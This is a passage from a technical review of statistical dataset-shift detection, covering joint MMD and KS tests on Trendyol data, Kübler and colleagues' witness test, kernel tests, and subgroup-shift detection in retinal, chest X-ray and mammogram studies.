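*Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, a paper from the Turkish online marketplace Trendyol, studies a related kind of change, in which the rule that assigns the labels changes but the distribution of the inputs stays fixed. It uses 20 simulated data streams from five families. Tests on inputs alone can't detect this change, as explained earlier, so the paper adds the label as an extra column and tests inputs and labels together.

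Four joint tests compared the first half of each stream with the second and detected a change in all 20 streams: exact MMD, a faster approximation of it, KS on random projections, and the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, which averages distances along random directions. Column-wise KS detected every change in three of the families and none in the other two, SINE and MIXED. If a new rule swaps two equally common labels, each column keeps its distribution and only the relationship between columns changes.

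These rates come only from streams that change, so a test that always raised an alarm would also reach 100%. This matters for the sliced Wasserstein distance, which used a fixed cut-off and raised false alarms in at least half of the team's comparisons on unshifted images.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The team compared neighbouring windows of 5,000 rows along each stream. In three of the four families shown, the p-value of exact MMD fell below 5% around every change and stayed high between changes. Column-wise KS found none of the changes in SINE or MIXED. KS on random projections succeeded only partly, and in only two families.

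Labels often arrive late, which limits the practical use of this approach. The Trendyol team suggests adding the model's predictions when the true outcomes are missing. But predictions depend only on the inputs, so if the input distribution doesn't change, neither does the joint distribution of inputs and predictions, and a test that includes predictions can't detect a change in the true labelling rule.

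When some target labels are available, Maia Polo and colleagues offer a way to tell the kinds of change apart. They measure shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which splits exactly into two parts:

KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X)

Classifiers trained to tell source data from target data estimate the total shift and the part due to the inputs. Subtracting the input part from the total leaves the change in the relation between input and label. In simulations, the resulting test detected changes in this relation more often than the alternatives tested.

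### An e-commerce table with 137.5 million rows

The Trendyol team also tested a table from its live recommendation system. Of its 158 numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros. The team kept the other ten, three of them identifiers, and added an artificial label. Before the shift, the label is positive if a collection of products has any visual similarity to the product it was built around. After the shift, some labels depend on textual similarity instead, but the input columns don't change.

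The team divided the table into 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample. The shift began 60% of the way through the table and followed a sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring pattern. The strong version changed up to about 26% of the labels in a block, and the weak version about 1.4%.

Column-wise KS raised an alarm on every block, shifted or not. Two identifier columns caused this, one with about 5.9 million distinct values and the other with 183,000. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 of each block, and the identifiers in these samples had a KS gap of about 0.20 regardless of the injected shift, compared with about 0.06 for the label column.

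For 11 columns and these sample sizes, the threshold is 0.021, so the label column alone would have revealed the strong shift if the identifiers had not already triggered the alarm. The team did not rerun the test without the identifiers or with random samples, so it is unclear whether the many distinct values or the sampling caused the problem. Either way, removing the identifier columns is an easy first step, because nobody monitoring this table needs to know that product numbers differ between blocks.

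The most successful test was the fast approximation of MMD. For each row, it computes the cosines of 200 random combinations of the columns, then averages each of the 200 cosines over all rows in a sample. The squared distance between two samples' averages approximates the MMD, and computing time grows only linearly with the number of rows. Each block took 2.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for exact MMD on just 3,000 rows.

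| Test on the e-commerce table | Strong shift: detection | Strong shift: false alarms | Weak shift: detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random features | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | about 10% | 10–17% |
| Column-wise KS | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 80.4% is an average over the four patterns. The test detected 95% of shifted blocks after a sudden change but 71% after a gradual or incremental one, where the first blocks contain few changed labels. In the weak version, the test detected nothing, and the sliced Wasserstein distance flagged shifted blocks barely more often than it raised false alarms.

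The false-alarm rate of 3.2% is based on very little data. Each pattern has 29 or 38 unshifted blocks, and the test raised one alarm among them, always on the same block. The rows in that block are unusual, with collections 19% larger than average, so the test was arguably right to flag it. The team also set the threshold using 29 of the unshifted blocks, including this one, and then counted false alarms on some of the same blocks.

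This experiment doesn't show that joint tests beat column-wise ones on tables, either. Exact MMD and KS on random projections are joint tests too, and they raised false alarms on 98% and 100% of unshifted blocks, respectively. MMD with random features was the only test whose threshold the team had fitted to unshifted data. The injected change also isn't confined to the relation between columns. At full strength, it raises the share of positive labels from 22% to about 32%, so counting the positive labels in each block would have revealed it.

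## Tests that learn what differs, run on the same images in 2022

Most of the 2019 pairs fix the representation before any target images arrive. Only the domain classifier learns from the two samples, and it did badly, detecting 21% of shifts with 100 target images. In 2022, Kübler and colleagues tested a better version of the same idea on the same image shifts. Their *witness test*, which trains a function on raw pixels to separate source from target, detected 46% of shifts with 100 images, 67% with 1,000 and 87% with 10,000. The best 2019 pair, BBSDs with KS, detected 47%, 70% and 79% at the same sample sizes.

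### How the witness test works

A *witness* is a function h that gives each image a single number. The test has four steps:

1. Split the source sample and the target sample at random into halves.
2. Label the source images in the first halves 1 and the target images 0, and train h to predict these labels with the smallest squared error.
3. Apply h to the held-out halves and subtract the target mean from the source mean. The difference is the test statistic τ.
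4. Shuffle the held-out values between the two groups B times. If T of the shuffles give a difference at least as large, the p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1).

Adding one to both numbers keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, however few shuffles the analyst makes. Shuffling also takes little compute, because h processes each held-out image once and needs no retraining. On two low-dimensional datasets without a shift, Kübler and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 4.8% and 4.3% at the 5% level.

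For the training step they used AutoGluon, a program that automatically trains, tunes and combines many models within a time limit, which they set to five minutes. They chose its tool for tabular data, which treated each pixel as a column and had no built-in way to account for which pixels were next to each other.

### Why minimising squared error gives the most powerful test

The aim is to detect as many shifts as possible. Standard software can't maximise the detection rate directly, but Kübler and colleagues proved that minimising squared error has the same effect.

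Suppose the held-out halves are equal in size and contain N images in total. If N is large, a test at the 5% level detects the shift with a probability of about

Φ(√N · SNR − 1.645), where SNR = τ/σ and σ² = 2(Var_P h + Var_Q h)

Here τ is the true difference between the means of h over source and target images, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Var_P h and Var_Q h are the variances of h over source and target images, respectively. For a given N, the detection rate depends only on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, SNR. At an SNR of 0.2, the test detects half of the shifts with 68 held-out images and 80% with 155.

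Multiplying h by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the SNR. Training can therefore choose the scale γ and the offset ν freely to bring γh + ν as close as possible to the labels. Let a and b be the means of h over source and target, so that τ = a − b, and let V be the average of the two variances. The squared error, averaged over both groups, is

γ²V + ½(1 − γa − ν)² + ½(γb + ν)²

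The last two terms are the squared distances of the two group means from their labels. The unsquared distances add up to 1 − γτ whatever ν is, so the best ν makes them equal, and the error becomes γ²V + ¼(1 − γτ)². The best scale is γ = τ/(4V + τ²). Substituting it gives

smallest error = V/(4V + τ²) = ¼ · 1/(1 + SNR²)

because σ² = 4V. A smaller error therefore always means a larger SNR, and the function with the smallest possible error is the best possible witness. With equal samples, this function is the probability that an image came from the source, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the source and target densities. The usual loss for training classifiers, cross-entropy, has the same optimum. A classifier's predicted probability should therefore work as well as a function trained by squared error, and in the experiments it did, with the same 67% at 1,000 images and 87% at 10,000.

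The proof concerns the error on new images, so memorising the training half doesn't help. The choice of software therefore matters. With a ten-minute limit, AutoGluon reached 88% at 10,000 images, while Auto-Sklearn, a similar program, reached 49%. On particle physics data, increasing AutoGluon's training time from one minute to ten lowered its detection rate from 33% to 25% of runs with 3,000 examples in each sample, but raised it from 84% to 93% with 8,000. Kübler and colleagues attribute the losses at small samples to overfitting.

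### Why a yes-or-no classifier detects less

A domain classifier that outputs only "source" or "target" is also a witness, with h equal to 1 or 0. On balanced data its accuracy depends only on τ, so a test of accuracy is a witness test. It gives an image just over the boundary the same weight as one far beyond it.

Suppose source and target are normal distributions with the same variance and slightly different means. The best witness is then nearly a straight line, and its SNR is 0.5 times the shift in standard deviations. Converting its output to yes or no with a cut-off at the midpoint lowers that factor to about 0.4. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the SNR, the yes-or-no version needs about 57% more held-out images. If instead a shift makes some images unmistakable and leaves the rest unchanged, the best witness takes only two values, and a cut-off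 between them loses nothing.

With 500 images, the test that used a classifier's predicted probabilities detected 61% of the image shifts, and the test that used its yes-or-no answers detected 51%. The yes-or-no test needed 1,000 images to reach 59%. With 10,000 images, the two tests detected 87% and 86%, respectively.

The loss is greatest with 10 images in each sample, where the rates are 19% and 3%. The test then has ten held-out images, and with a yes-or-no classifier it rejects only if the classifier makes at most one mistake. With continuous values, there are 252 ways to divide the ten images into two groups of five, and the test rejects if the true division ranks among the top 12. It can reject even with two images on the wrong side of the boundary, if they are not far over it.

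### Detection rates on the 2019 shifts

The table gives detection rates in percent, averaged over all shifts, values of δ and both image collections.

| Test | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSDs with KS (2019) | 19 | 28 | 47 | 47 | 51 | 65 | 70 | 79 |
| Domain classifier (2019) | 1 | 3 | 11 | 21 | 28 | 42 | 51 | 67 |
| Witness, raw pixels | 17 | 24 | 37 | 46 | 50 | 62 | 67 | 87 |
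| Witness, classifier outputs | 18 | 29 | 42 | 47 | 47 | 64 | 65 | 72 |
| Yes-or-no classifier, raw pixels | 3 | 14 | 31 | 43 | 49 | 51 | 59 | 86 |
| MMDAgg, raw pixels | 20 | 28 | 40 | 43 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 79 |
| MMD-D, raw pixels | 22 | 19 | 25 | 36 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 65 |

The yes-or-no classifier uses raw pixels and binary answers, like the 2019 domain classifier, but it detected twice as many shifts with 100 images. Kübler and colleagues attribute the gain to AutoGluon, since the 2019 experiments trained one fixed network for every shift. Part of the gain may come from replacing the overly strict binomial test with a permutation test.

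The 2022 paper copied the 2019 rates from Rabanser and colleagues instead of rerunning those pairs. The two sets of results come from different random splits and perhaps from attacks of different strength, so a gap of two or three points between them means little.

The source samples probably differed as well. The 2019 KS tests seem to have compared the target with most or all of the 10,000 validation images, whereas a witness test with 100 target images had only 100 source images and used half of each set for training. BBSDs also relies on a classifier trained on 40,000 or 50,000 labelled source images, none of which the raw-pixel witness used. For an analyst with no trained model and only two small samples, 46% against 47% is a good result for the witness. But someone monitoring a deployed classifier already has the model and usually has plenty of source data, so BBSDs would usually have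 these advantages in practice too.

### The same test on classifier outputs

Kübler and colleagues also trained a witness on the ten class probabilities of a pretrained classifier, the representation that BBSDs uses. Unlike the KS test, a witness can combine the ten probabilities, for example when two of them change together. It still did no better than KS at most sample sizes. The witness reached 65% against 70% for KS at 1,000 images, and 72% against 79% at 10,000.

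One likely reason is that KS with Bonferroni needs no training, so it can use every image for the test, while the witness test uses half of them for training. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that an equal split is generally not optimal. They suggest training two witnesses, one on each half, and applying each to the other half. Every image would then contribute to the test statistic, but the two results would depend on each other, and the shuffling procedure would no longer give reliable p-values.

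### Two kernel tests that adapt to the data

The ordinary MMD test uses a single kernel width, and the 2018 preprint of the image benchmark showed that a poor choice can ruin the test. *MMDAgg* runs the test with several kernels and rejects if any of them rejects, with thresholds adjusted to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. It needs no training, so it can use all the data for testing. On raw pixels with 50 images, it detected 40% of shifts, compared with 22% for the 2019 single-kernel MMD test. With 1,000 images, the rates were 58% and 55%.

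The settings make these numbers hard to interpret. Kübler and colleagues used 11 Laplacian kernels, whose similarity falls exponentially with distance, and report widths between 2¹⁰ and 2²⁰ times the median distance between images. At such widths, the similarity falls almost linearly across the data. The 11 kernels then give practically the same test, so the improvement over 2019 comes more from the kernel's shape than from combining several kernels. The developers of MMDAgg proposed different settings and published results for them in the FL-MMDAgg repository, so 58% is the rate for one configuration rather than for the method in general.

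*MMD-D* learns a single kernel by training a neural network on half of the data, then runs the test on the other half. The training makes the MMD, computed by applying the kernel to the network's features, as large as possible relative to its standard deviation. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), which introduced the method, compared CIFAR-10 with its re-collected version, using 1,000 images from each for training and 1,031 for the test. MMD-D detected the difference more often than five other tests, including two based on domain classifiers. On the injected shifts it did much worse, with a detection rate of 56% at 1,000 images and 65% at 10,000, the lowest in the table at that size. Kübler and colleagues used the network designs and training settings that MMD-D's developers had chosen for their own image tasks, and these may not suit noise or rotations.

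The two groups also disagree about whether learning a kernel is worthwhile. The developers of MMD-D argued that a kernel often detects more than a one-dimensional output such as a classifier's. Kübler and colleagues replied that, in large samples, one best possible kernel is h(x) · h(x′), where h is the best witness. This kernel contains no information beyond h, so an analyst might as well learn h directly. Their argument doesn't show which of the two is easier to learn from a few hundred images. The witness does better in the benchmark, but the benchmark compares a heavily tuned combination of models with one fixed network.

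### Faint noise explains the lead of raw pixels

With 1,000 images, the witness on raw pixels detected small noise in 63% of runs, and the witness on classifier outputs in 3%. With 10,000 images, the rates were 80% and 3%. Over all eight sample sizes, the witness on classifier outputs detected small noise in 10 of 240 runs (4%), about what false alarms alone would produce, so collecting more images doesn't help that witness.

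The next table separates the three noise shifts from the other seven. The averages come from the published rates for each shift, in percent.

| Test | Noise: 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | Other shifts: 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness, raw pixels | 50 | 76 | 88 | 44 | 64 | 87 |
| Witness, classifier outputs | 20 | 30 | 36 | 58 | 80 | 88 |
| BBSDs with KS (2019) | 27 | 40 | 49 | 59 | 83 | 93 |

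The raw-pixel test ranks first overall at 10,000 images because three of the ten injected shifts are noise. Without the noise shifts, the pretrained outputs are far ahead of raw pixels at 100 and 1,000 images, and raw pixels only match the witness test on those outputs at 10,000.

Kübler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A pretrained classifier reduces each image to ten informative numbers. A witness needs few examples to find a difference among those numbers, but it can't find one that the classifier has discarded. Raw pixels retain almost any difference, but the witness has to find it among 784 or 3,072 numbers. With 10,000 images and every target image altered, the raw-pixel witness detected every shift in every run, while BBSDs with KS had a detection rate of 86%.

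### How much MNIST's black background helps

Some border pixels are black in every MNIST digit, so noise of any size shows there, and a learned function can combine several of these pixels to recognise nearly every noisy image. Photographs have no pixel that always has the same value. Tests on raw pixels could therefore be detecting noise mainly in MNIST, but Kübler and colleagues report only rates that combine both collections.

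Half of the runs used MNIST, so any combined rate above 50% must include detections on CIFAR-10. For small noise, the raw-pixel witness had detection rates between 33% and 50% with 50 to 500 images, and all of those detections could have been on MNIST. With 1,000 images, it detected the shift in 19 of 30 runs (63%), so at least four detections were on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images, at least nine detections were on CIFAR-10.

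Black borders therefore can't explain the whole result at large sample sizes. Some photographs contain areas of pure white or black, where noise may leave a similar trace. By the same arithmetic, the raw-pixel witness reaches at least about 34% across all shifts on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, and 74% with 10,000.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reran three older pairs and reported results separately for each image collection. These pairs, which test pixels or random projections of pixels, did much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images, all three detected every combined image and label shift on MNIST and about 60% on CIFAR-10. MMD detected 60% of label shifts on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. For adversarial images on CIFAR-10, the two KS pairs detected none and MMD detected 7%. A witness test might detect more, but these results are a reason not to expect it to match its average detection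 rate on other photographs.

### Five doubtful row labels

Five rows in Kübler and colleagues' table of rates for each shift probably have the wrong labels. The rows labeled small, medium and large image shift, adversarial, and knock-out seem to be adversarial, knock-out, and small, medium and large image shift, respectively.

Their appendix allows a stricter check than the comparison with the 2019 rates, because it also averages the rates by strength, apparently using the 2019 groups. For the raw-pixel witness with 1,000 images:

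| Group | Published average | Average using the printed labels | Average using the proposed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 47 | 67 | 47 |
| Medium shifts | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Large shifts | 88 | 78 | 88 |

The proposed labels also reproduce the published averages at the other seven sample sizes. This alone shows only that the two tables disagree, since the mistake could be in the grouping. But the printed knock-out row has a detection rate of 97% at 10,000 images, which is too high for a knock-out. Even a witness that recognised every zero would detect the removal of a tenth of them in slightly under half of runs, so its average over the three fractions removed would be about 82%. The row labels are therefore more likely to be wrong.

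The check establishes only part of the order. It implies that the row printed as knock-out is the large image shift, because that is the only shift missing from the large group. The rows printed as medium and large image shift must be the knock-out and the small image shift, probably in that order, given the 2019 rates. The remaining two rows are adversarial images and medium image shifts, whose 2019 rates are too similar to tell which is which.

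The proceedings version by Kübler and colleagues has the same labels and figures, and the relabelling remains an inference until someone checks it against the public experiment code. The relabelling does not affect the noise rows, the overall rates or the averages over seven shifts given above. It also does not affect the conclusion that, at 1,000 images, pretrained outputs help with shifts other than noise, because the witness on those outputs has the higher rate in all five doubtful rows.

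A second error is in the averages by shift strength. For the witness test on classifier outputs, these averages are printed one column too far to the right, so the rate under 10,000 images is the rate for 1,000.

### Later tests on similar shifts

Later studies have borrowed the 2019 shifts but usually changed their strength or the affected fraction, so their detection rates can't be added to the table above. *MAGDiff* (2023) compares activations inside a trained network with the network's output probabilities, on five image collections. It uses noise, blur and image shifts at six strengths, with δ between 25% and 100%. The experimenters chose the strengths so that the weakest shifts were almost undetectable with either representation and the strongest were very easy to detect. This makes the comparison between the two fair, but the average rates depend on the strengths chosen.

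Wang, Xu and Tang (2024), in *Half-KFN*, address the case in which only 1% to 10% of images change. They start from BBSDs and look at each source image's k *farthest* neighbours among images with the same predicted class. The statistic is the share of these neighbours that come from the target:

T = [1/(n₁k)] × (number of source–target pairs in which the target image is one of the source image's k farthest neighbours)

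where n₁ is the number of source images. Suppose the classifier is very confident about almost every image it labels "cat", but an alteration has lowered its confidence on three target images. Those three are then the farthest neighbours of nearly every source cat, and T is high even though the averages have hardly moved. The restriction to one predicted class is essential, because otherwise the farthest neighbour of a cat would usually be an ordinary image of something else.

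Wang and colleagues report that their method has higher detection rates than conventional tests for such small fractions. Like the tail-run test described earlier, it depends on where the few most unusual images come from. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can't detect noise that leaves them unchanged.

In a newer kernel test, Santoro and Panaretos (2025, *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*) compare the covariance of kernel features as well as their means. They report large gains when the difference is subtle or the dimension is high. Their image trials compare MNIST with generated digits and CIFAR-10 with its re-collected version, so the results do not show whether the test would detect more of the 2019 shifts than BBSDs or the raw-pixel witness.

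## Medical images in 2024: changes in who is scanned and how well

Most of the earlier image experiments altered pixels or removed classes. A hospital is more likely to see a new mix of patients or to start taking poorer images. In a *subgroup shift*, the target contains a larger share of some patient groups or image qualities than the source, but every target image could also have come from the source. This can happen when a model validated on images of mixed quality is used at a clinic with a mediocre camera. No single image looks unusual, so a method that checks images one at a time would miss the shift.

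Individual images do stand out when children's X-rays appear at an adult hospital. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes an outlier detector that flags 85% of children's chest X-rays and 15% of adults'. If children make up 5 of the 100 images in a daily batch, the detector should flag about 18 images instead of 15. That difference is only one standard deviation of the daily count, so the method adds up each day's excess in a control chart. The chart detected the change quickly but raised some false alarms before the change occurred.

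To inject a subgroup shift, experimenters resample real records and leave the pixels alone. They need to know each patient's attributes, but the tests don't use them. Suppose a subgroup with image distribution A makes up a share π of the source, and everyone else has distribution B. If the target contains only the subgroup, then

target − source = A − [πA + (1 − π)B] = (1 − π)(A − B)

The total variation distance between source and target is therefore at most 1 − π, so a shift towards a group that already dominates the source is small, even if that group's images look very different from the rest.

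### Three tests on retinal photographs

Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients, collected in California. They trained a 50-layer image classifier (ResNet-50) to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. The model detected 50% to 79% of the cases that needed a referral, depending on the patients' ethnic group, so a change in the mix of patients could affect how many cases it misses.

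The study compared three tests. The first used another ResNet-50 as a domain classifier and, like the witness test, compared its mean output on held-out source and target images. The second was MMD-D, a kernel test that learns its kernel from part of the data. The third was BBSDs, which applies KS tests with Bonferroni correction to the grading model's five class probabilities.

The table shows how many training images per side (from each of source and target) the domain-classifier test used to reach the given detection rate, with 500 test images per side.

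| Target contains only | Share of source | Largest possible total variation | Training images per side | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of insufficient quality | 0% | 1.00 | 100 | 100% |
| Asian patients | 5% | 0.95 | 500 | 100% |
| Patients of African descent | 8% | 0.92 | 500 | 100% |
| Patients with co-morbidities | 10% | 0.90 | 500 | 100% |
| White patients | 11% | 0.89 | 100 | 100% |
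| Images of merely adequate quality | 40% | 0.60 | 500 | 100% |
| Women | 60% | 0.40 | 30,000 | 79% |
| Latin American patients | 70% | 0.30 | 2,000 | Close to 100% |

Koch and colleagues summarise the quality and co-morbidity results as perfect detection at a sample size of 1,000, meaning 500 training and 500 test images from each side, or 2,000 images altogether. The shift to images of insufficient quality is not a subgroup shift, because the source contained no such images. It was much easier to detect, taking about 150 images from each side, of which 100 were training images and about 50 were test images.

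All three tests detected shifts towards rarer ethnic groups more easily. Koch and colleagues suggest that a target consisting of a rare group resembles one consisting of outliers. A simpler reason is that the factor 1 − π in the formula above is about 0.9 for the three smaller groups and 0.3 for Latin American patients. This factor doesn't explain the result for sex, since it is larger for a shift to only women than for a shift to Latin American patients, yet detecting the shift to women took far more training images. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the difference between A and B is probably very faint in this case.

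For all three tests, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen 5%.

The formula also gives the smallest difference that the KS test can detect in the grading model's outputs. With 500 images per side and five probabilities, the cumulative distributions of the two sides must be 0.103 apart. A shift to women only shrinks the gap between women's and men's outputs to 40% of its size, so that gap would have to be 0.26 for the test to detect the shift. For the co-morbidity shift, a gap of 0.11 between patients with and without co-morbidities would be enough. In the experiments, the KS test missed the sex shift and detected the co-morbidity shift in every run, even with 100 test images per side. Koch and colleagues think that other eye diseases probably influence the grades the model predicts.

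Part of the domain classifier's advantage arises because the experiment counts only test images. The KS test needs no training images from the target, yet it received the same 500 test images as the other two tests. In the sex experiment, the domain-classifier test used 30,500 images per side. A monitor with that many new images could give them all to the KS test, which would then need a gap of only 0.013 to detect a shift, or 0.033 between women's and men's outputs. Koch and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show which test detects shift better with the same total number of images.

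### How much of the lead comes from the network

Koch and colleagues repeated the quality experiment with smaller networks and smaller images, using 1,000 training images per side. The table gives the detection rates in percent.

| Test | Network | Image width in pixels | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | ResNet-50 | 512 | 81 | 100 |
| Domain classifier | ResNet-18 | 512 | 74 | 99 |
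| Domain classifier | Four convolutional layers | 512 | 6 | 18 |
| Domain classifier | ResNet-50 | 96 | 45 | 98 |
| MMD-D | ResNet-50 | 96 | 15 | 42 |

The paper does not state the image width for the two smaller networks, but its ResNet-50 figures in that comparison are the ones for 512 pixels.

A domain-classifier test can perform badly with the wrong network. With four convolutional layers, it detected the shift in 18% of runs, fewer than MMD-D. The results section likens this four-layer network to the one in MMD-D, but according to the methods section, Koch and colleagues had already replaced MMD-D's small network with a ResNet-50 because the original did poorly on retinal images. A small network therefore doesn't explain why MMD-D did worse than the full domain classifier.

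The fair comparison is therefore between the last two rows, where both tests use a ResNet-50 and images 96 pixels wide. The domain classifier detected 98% of the shifts and MMD-D 42%, so neither network size nor resolution explains the gap. Koch and colleagues suspect the gap comes from training, because researchers know how to train an image classifier well but have much less experience training a network to maximise the MMD between two small batches. Koch and colleagues also maximised the MMD itself, whereas the method's developers maximised it relative to its standard deviation.

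How much a small network weakens detection depends on the amount of training data. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) ran nearly the same retinal experiments in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, using the full training set of about 78,000 images. The four-layer domain classifier detected the quality shift in 49% of runs with 100 test images and in every run with 500. MMD-D, again with a ResNet-50, detected it in 22% and 94% of runs, respectively. When they trained on 1% of the data, the ResNet-50 domain classifier still detected 72% of the shifts with 100 test images, while MMD-D fell to 14% and KS on the outputs to 3%.

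Resolution mattered most for detecting a shift in patient sex. With the full training set and 500 test images, the domain classifier detected this shift in every run at 512 pixels but in only 66% of runs at 96 pixels. The differences between women's and men's retinas are apparently fine details that shrinking the image partly removes.

The 2023 preprint also tested weaker shifts in image quality. In one, images of adequate quality were five times as likely to enter the target data, which raised their share from 40% to 77%. The domain classifier still detected this shift reliably, while the other two tests lost more of their power.

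The same ranking held on two other collections. One contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the shift limited the target to a single hospital. The domain classifier detected this very reliably and MMD-D did well from about 50 images per side, but the detection rate of KS on the outputs varied a lot between hospitals. The other collection, MNIST, showed that a test on outputs can miss a subgroup shift that reduces accuracy. A rectangle covered part of each digit in half the source images and in all the target images. This lowered the digit classifier's accuracy from 95% to 92%, yet KS on its outputs rarely detected the shift, even with 500 images. At that sample size the test needs a gap of 0.109 between source and target. Since half the source digits were already covered, the outputs for covered and intact digits would have to be 0.22 apart.

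### Three representations of chest X-rays

Koch and colleagues changed the representation and the test together, but Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, varied only the representation, using MMD as the test throughout. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 findings such as pneumonia. The first representation was a 512-number code from an autoencoder trained on other chest X-ray collections, the second was the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third joined the two after normalising each.

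With 4,000 images in each sample, the joined representation was usually the most sensitive, and the outputs alone did nearly as well. The outputs might have done even better with KS, which Kore and colleagues did not try. In the 2019 benchmark, KS detected far more shifts than MMD on class probabilities.

In the main result, the joined representation revealed a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it revealed an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30%. For an "x% increase", the experimenters drew x% of the target only from the chosen group and the rest from the usual mix, so a group that makes up a share π of patients rises by x(1 − π) percentage points. Young adults were 6% of patients, so a 5% increase brings them to 10.7%, a rise of 4.7 points. Patients over 65 were 62%, so a 30% increase brings them to 73.4%, a rise of 11.4 points. The detector was therefore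 about 2.4 times as sensitive to young adults as to patients over 65, rather than the six times obtained by comparing 5% with 30%.

Kore and colleagues considered that rare groups might be easier to detect, but dropped the idea because inpatients (57% of patients) were easier to detect than outpatients (19%). That finding is compatible with the idea. The MMD between source and target equals x(1 − π) times the MMD between the group and everyone else. At the same x, the factor x(1 − π) is almost twice as large for outpatients, because 1 − π is 0.81 for them and 0.43 for inpatients. Inpatients can therefore be easier to detect only if their images differ from the rest by nearly twice as much as outpatients' images do.

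They describe the uneven sensitivity as a hint of inequity, because a monitor might detect changes that affect some patients and miss changes that affect others. Part of the unevenness is arithmetic and would arise with any representation, since a monitor with a single threshold will tend to detect growth in a minority sooner than equal nominal growth in a majority.

Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 images per sample, the p-value for an increase in male patients fell below 0.05 at an increase of 40%. With 500 images, it never fell below 0.1, even at the largest increase of 50%. The MMD grows in proportion to the size of the increase, while the value needed for detection shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. With an eighth of the images, detection should therefore require an increase about 2.8 times as large, or 113%, which is impossible. By the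 same rule, an increase in young adults of about 14% should be detectable with 500 images. The plotted p-values are averages over ten runs of each setting, so some individual runs with 500 images may well have rejected the null hypothesis.

Natural changes can be larger. Kore and colleagues also compared 30-day windows of X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 500 images per window and 30 days between windows. Using the joined representation, they detected both the start and the end of the first wave, with some delay. The disease produced a previously uncommon pattern in the lungs, and people with other illnesses came to hospital less often, which changed many images at once.

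### Outputs for disease, features for patients and scanners

None of these experiments isolated a change in how common the disease is. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared such a change with changes in patients and equipment. They used two chest X-ray collections, a set of mammograms from six scanners, and retinal photographs from three sources. They resampled these images to vary the frequency of disease (or of breast density classes, for mammograms), the share of women, and the mix of scanners or sources.

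The first detector was BBSDs with KS. The second applied MMD to *features*, the numbers in a network's last layer before its output, after reducing them to 32 principal components. The third, Duo, ran both and applied a Bonferroni correction to all their p-values. The source sample contained 1,000 or 2,000 images and the target sample 100 to 1,000. For mammograms, the source sample contained 1,000 exams and the target sample 50 to 250, with four images per exam. Each setting had 200 runs, compared with five in the 2019 benchmark.

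| Shift | BBSDs with KS | Features with MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Disease or class frequency, 1,000 images | Best detector | Below 50% on average |
| Share of women, chest X-rays | Below 5% | 85% with 250 images, 100% with 1,000 |
| Mix of scanners, 250 mammogram exams | 25% | At least 80%, except with a random network |

The figures for the share of women apply only to features from *self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without labels. Roschewitz and colleagues trained theirs to match two altered copies of the same image. Features from the diagnostic model itself, and from a network trained to name objects in ordinary photographs, did worse on this shift. Tests using either set missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in one chest X-ray collection, even with large samples. A self-supervised network trained only on ordinary photographs did about as well as one trained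 on medical images, and sometimes better.

In hospital records, too, a test on model outputs missed one kind of shift. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, 2025) applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, and detected shifts in age but not in sex.

The medical results fit the trade-off already seen on ordinary photographs. A model's outputs reveal changes related to its task but discard most other details, while its features keep those details but respond less to a change in disease frequency.

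Duo detected more than 80% of nearly every shift with 1,000 images. As with tabular data, combining the detectors costs little.

Roschewitz and colleagues left out the domain classifier, which performed best on retinal images in Koch and colleagues' study, because it needs new training for every target sample. Their results don't show whether pretrained features would have detected the sex shift in retinal images with fewer than 30,000 training images. Detecting a sex shift in chest X-rays is easier because the sexes differ visibly in many of them.

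False-alarm rates stayed near 5% except on mammograms, where the KS test on the outputs had a somewhat higher rate. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to the unequal class sizes, which can make small samples differ by chance. But a KS test already allows for chance differences between samples, whatever the class sizes. Another possible cause is that the standard KS test treats every image as independent, even though the four images in an exam come from the same woman. The MMD test kept each exam's images together when shuffling.

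### Working out which kind of shift occurred

An alarm is more useful if it indicates what to fix. If only the disease frequency has changed, developers can often recalibrate the model's outputs. If a new scanner is responsible, recalibration may make the model worse. Roschewitz and colleagues use their two detectors to separate these cases:

1. Run both detectors, and continue only if they find a shift.
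2. Estimate the class frequencies in the target from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the source to have the same class frequencies, and compare features again. If they no longer differ, the shift was in disease frequency alone.
4. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, the disease frequency has changed too.

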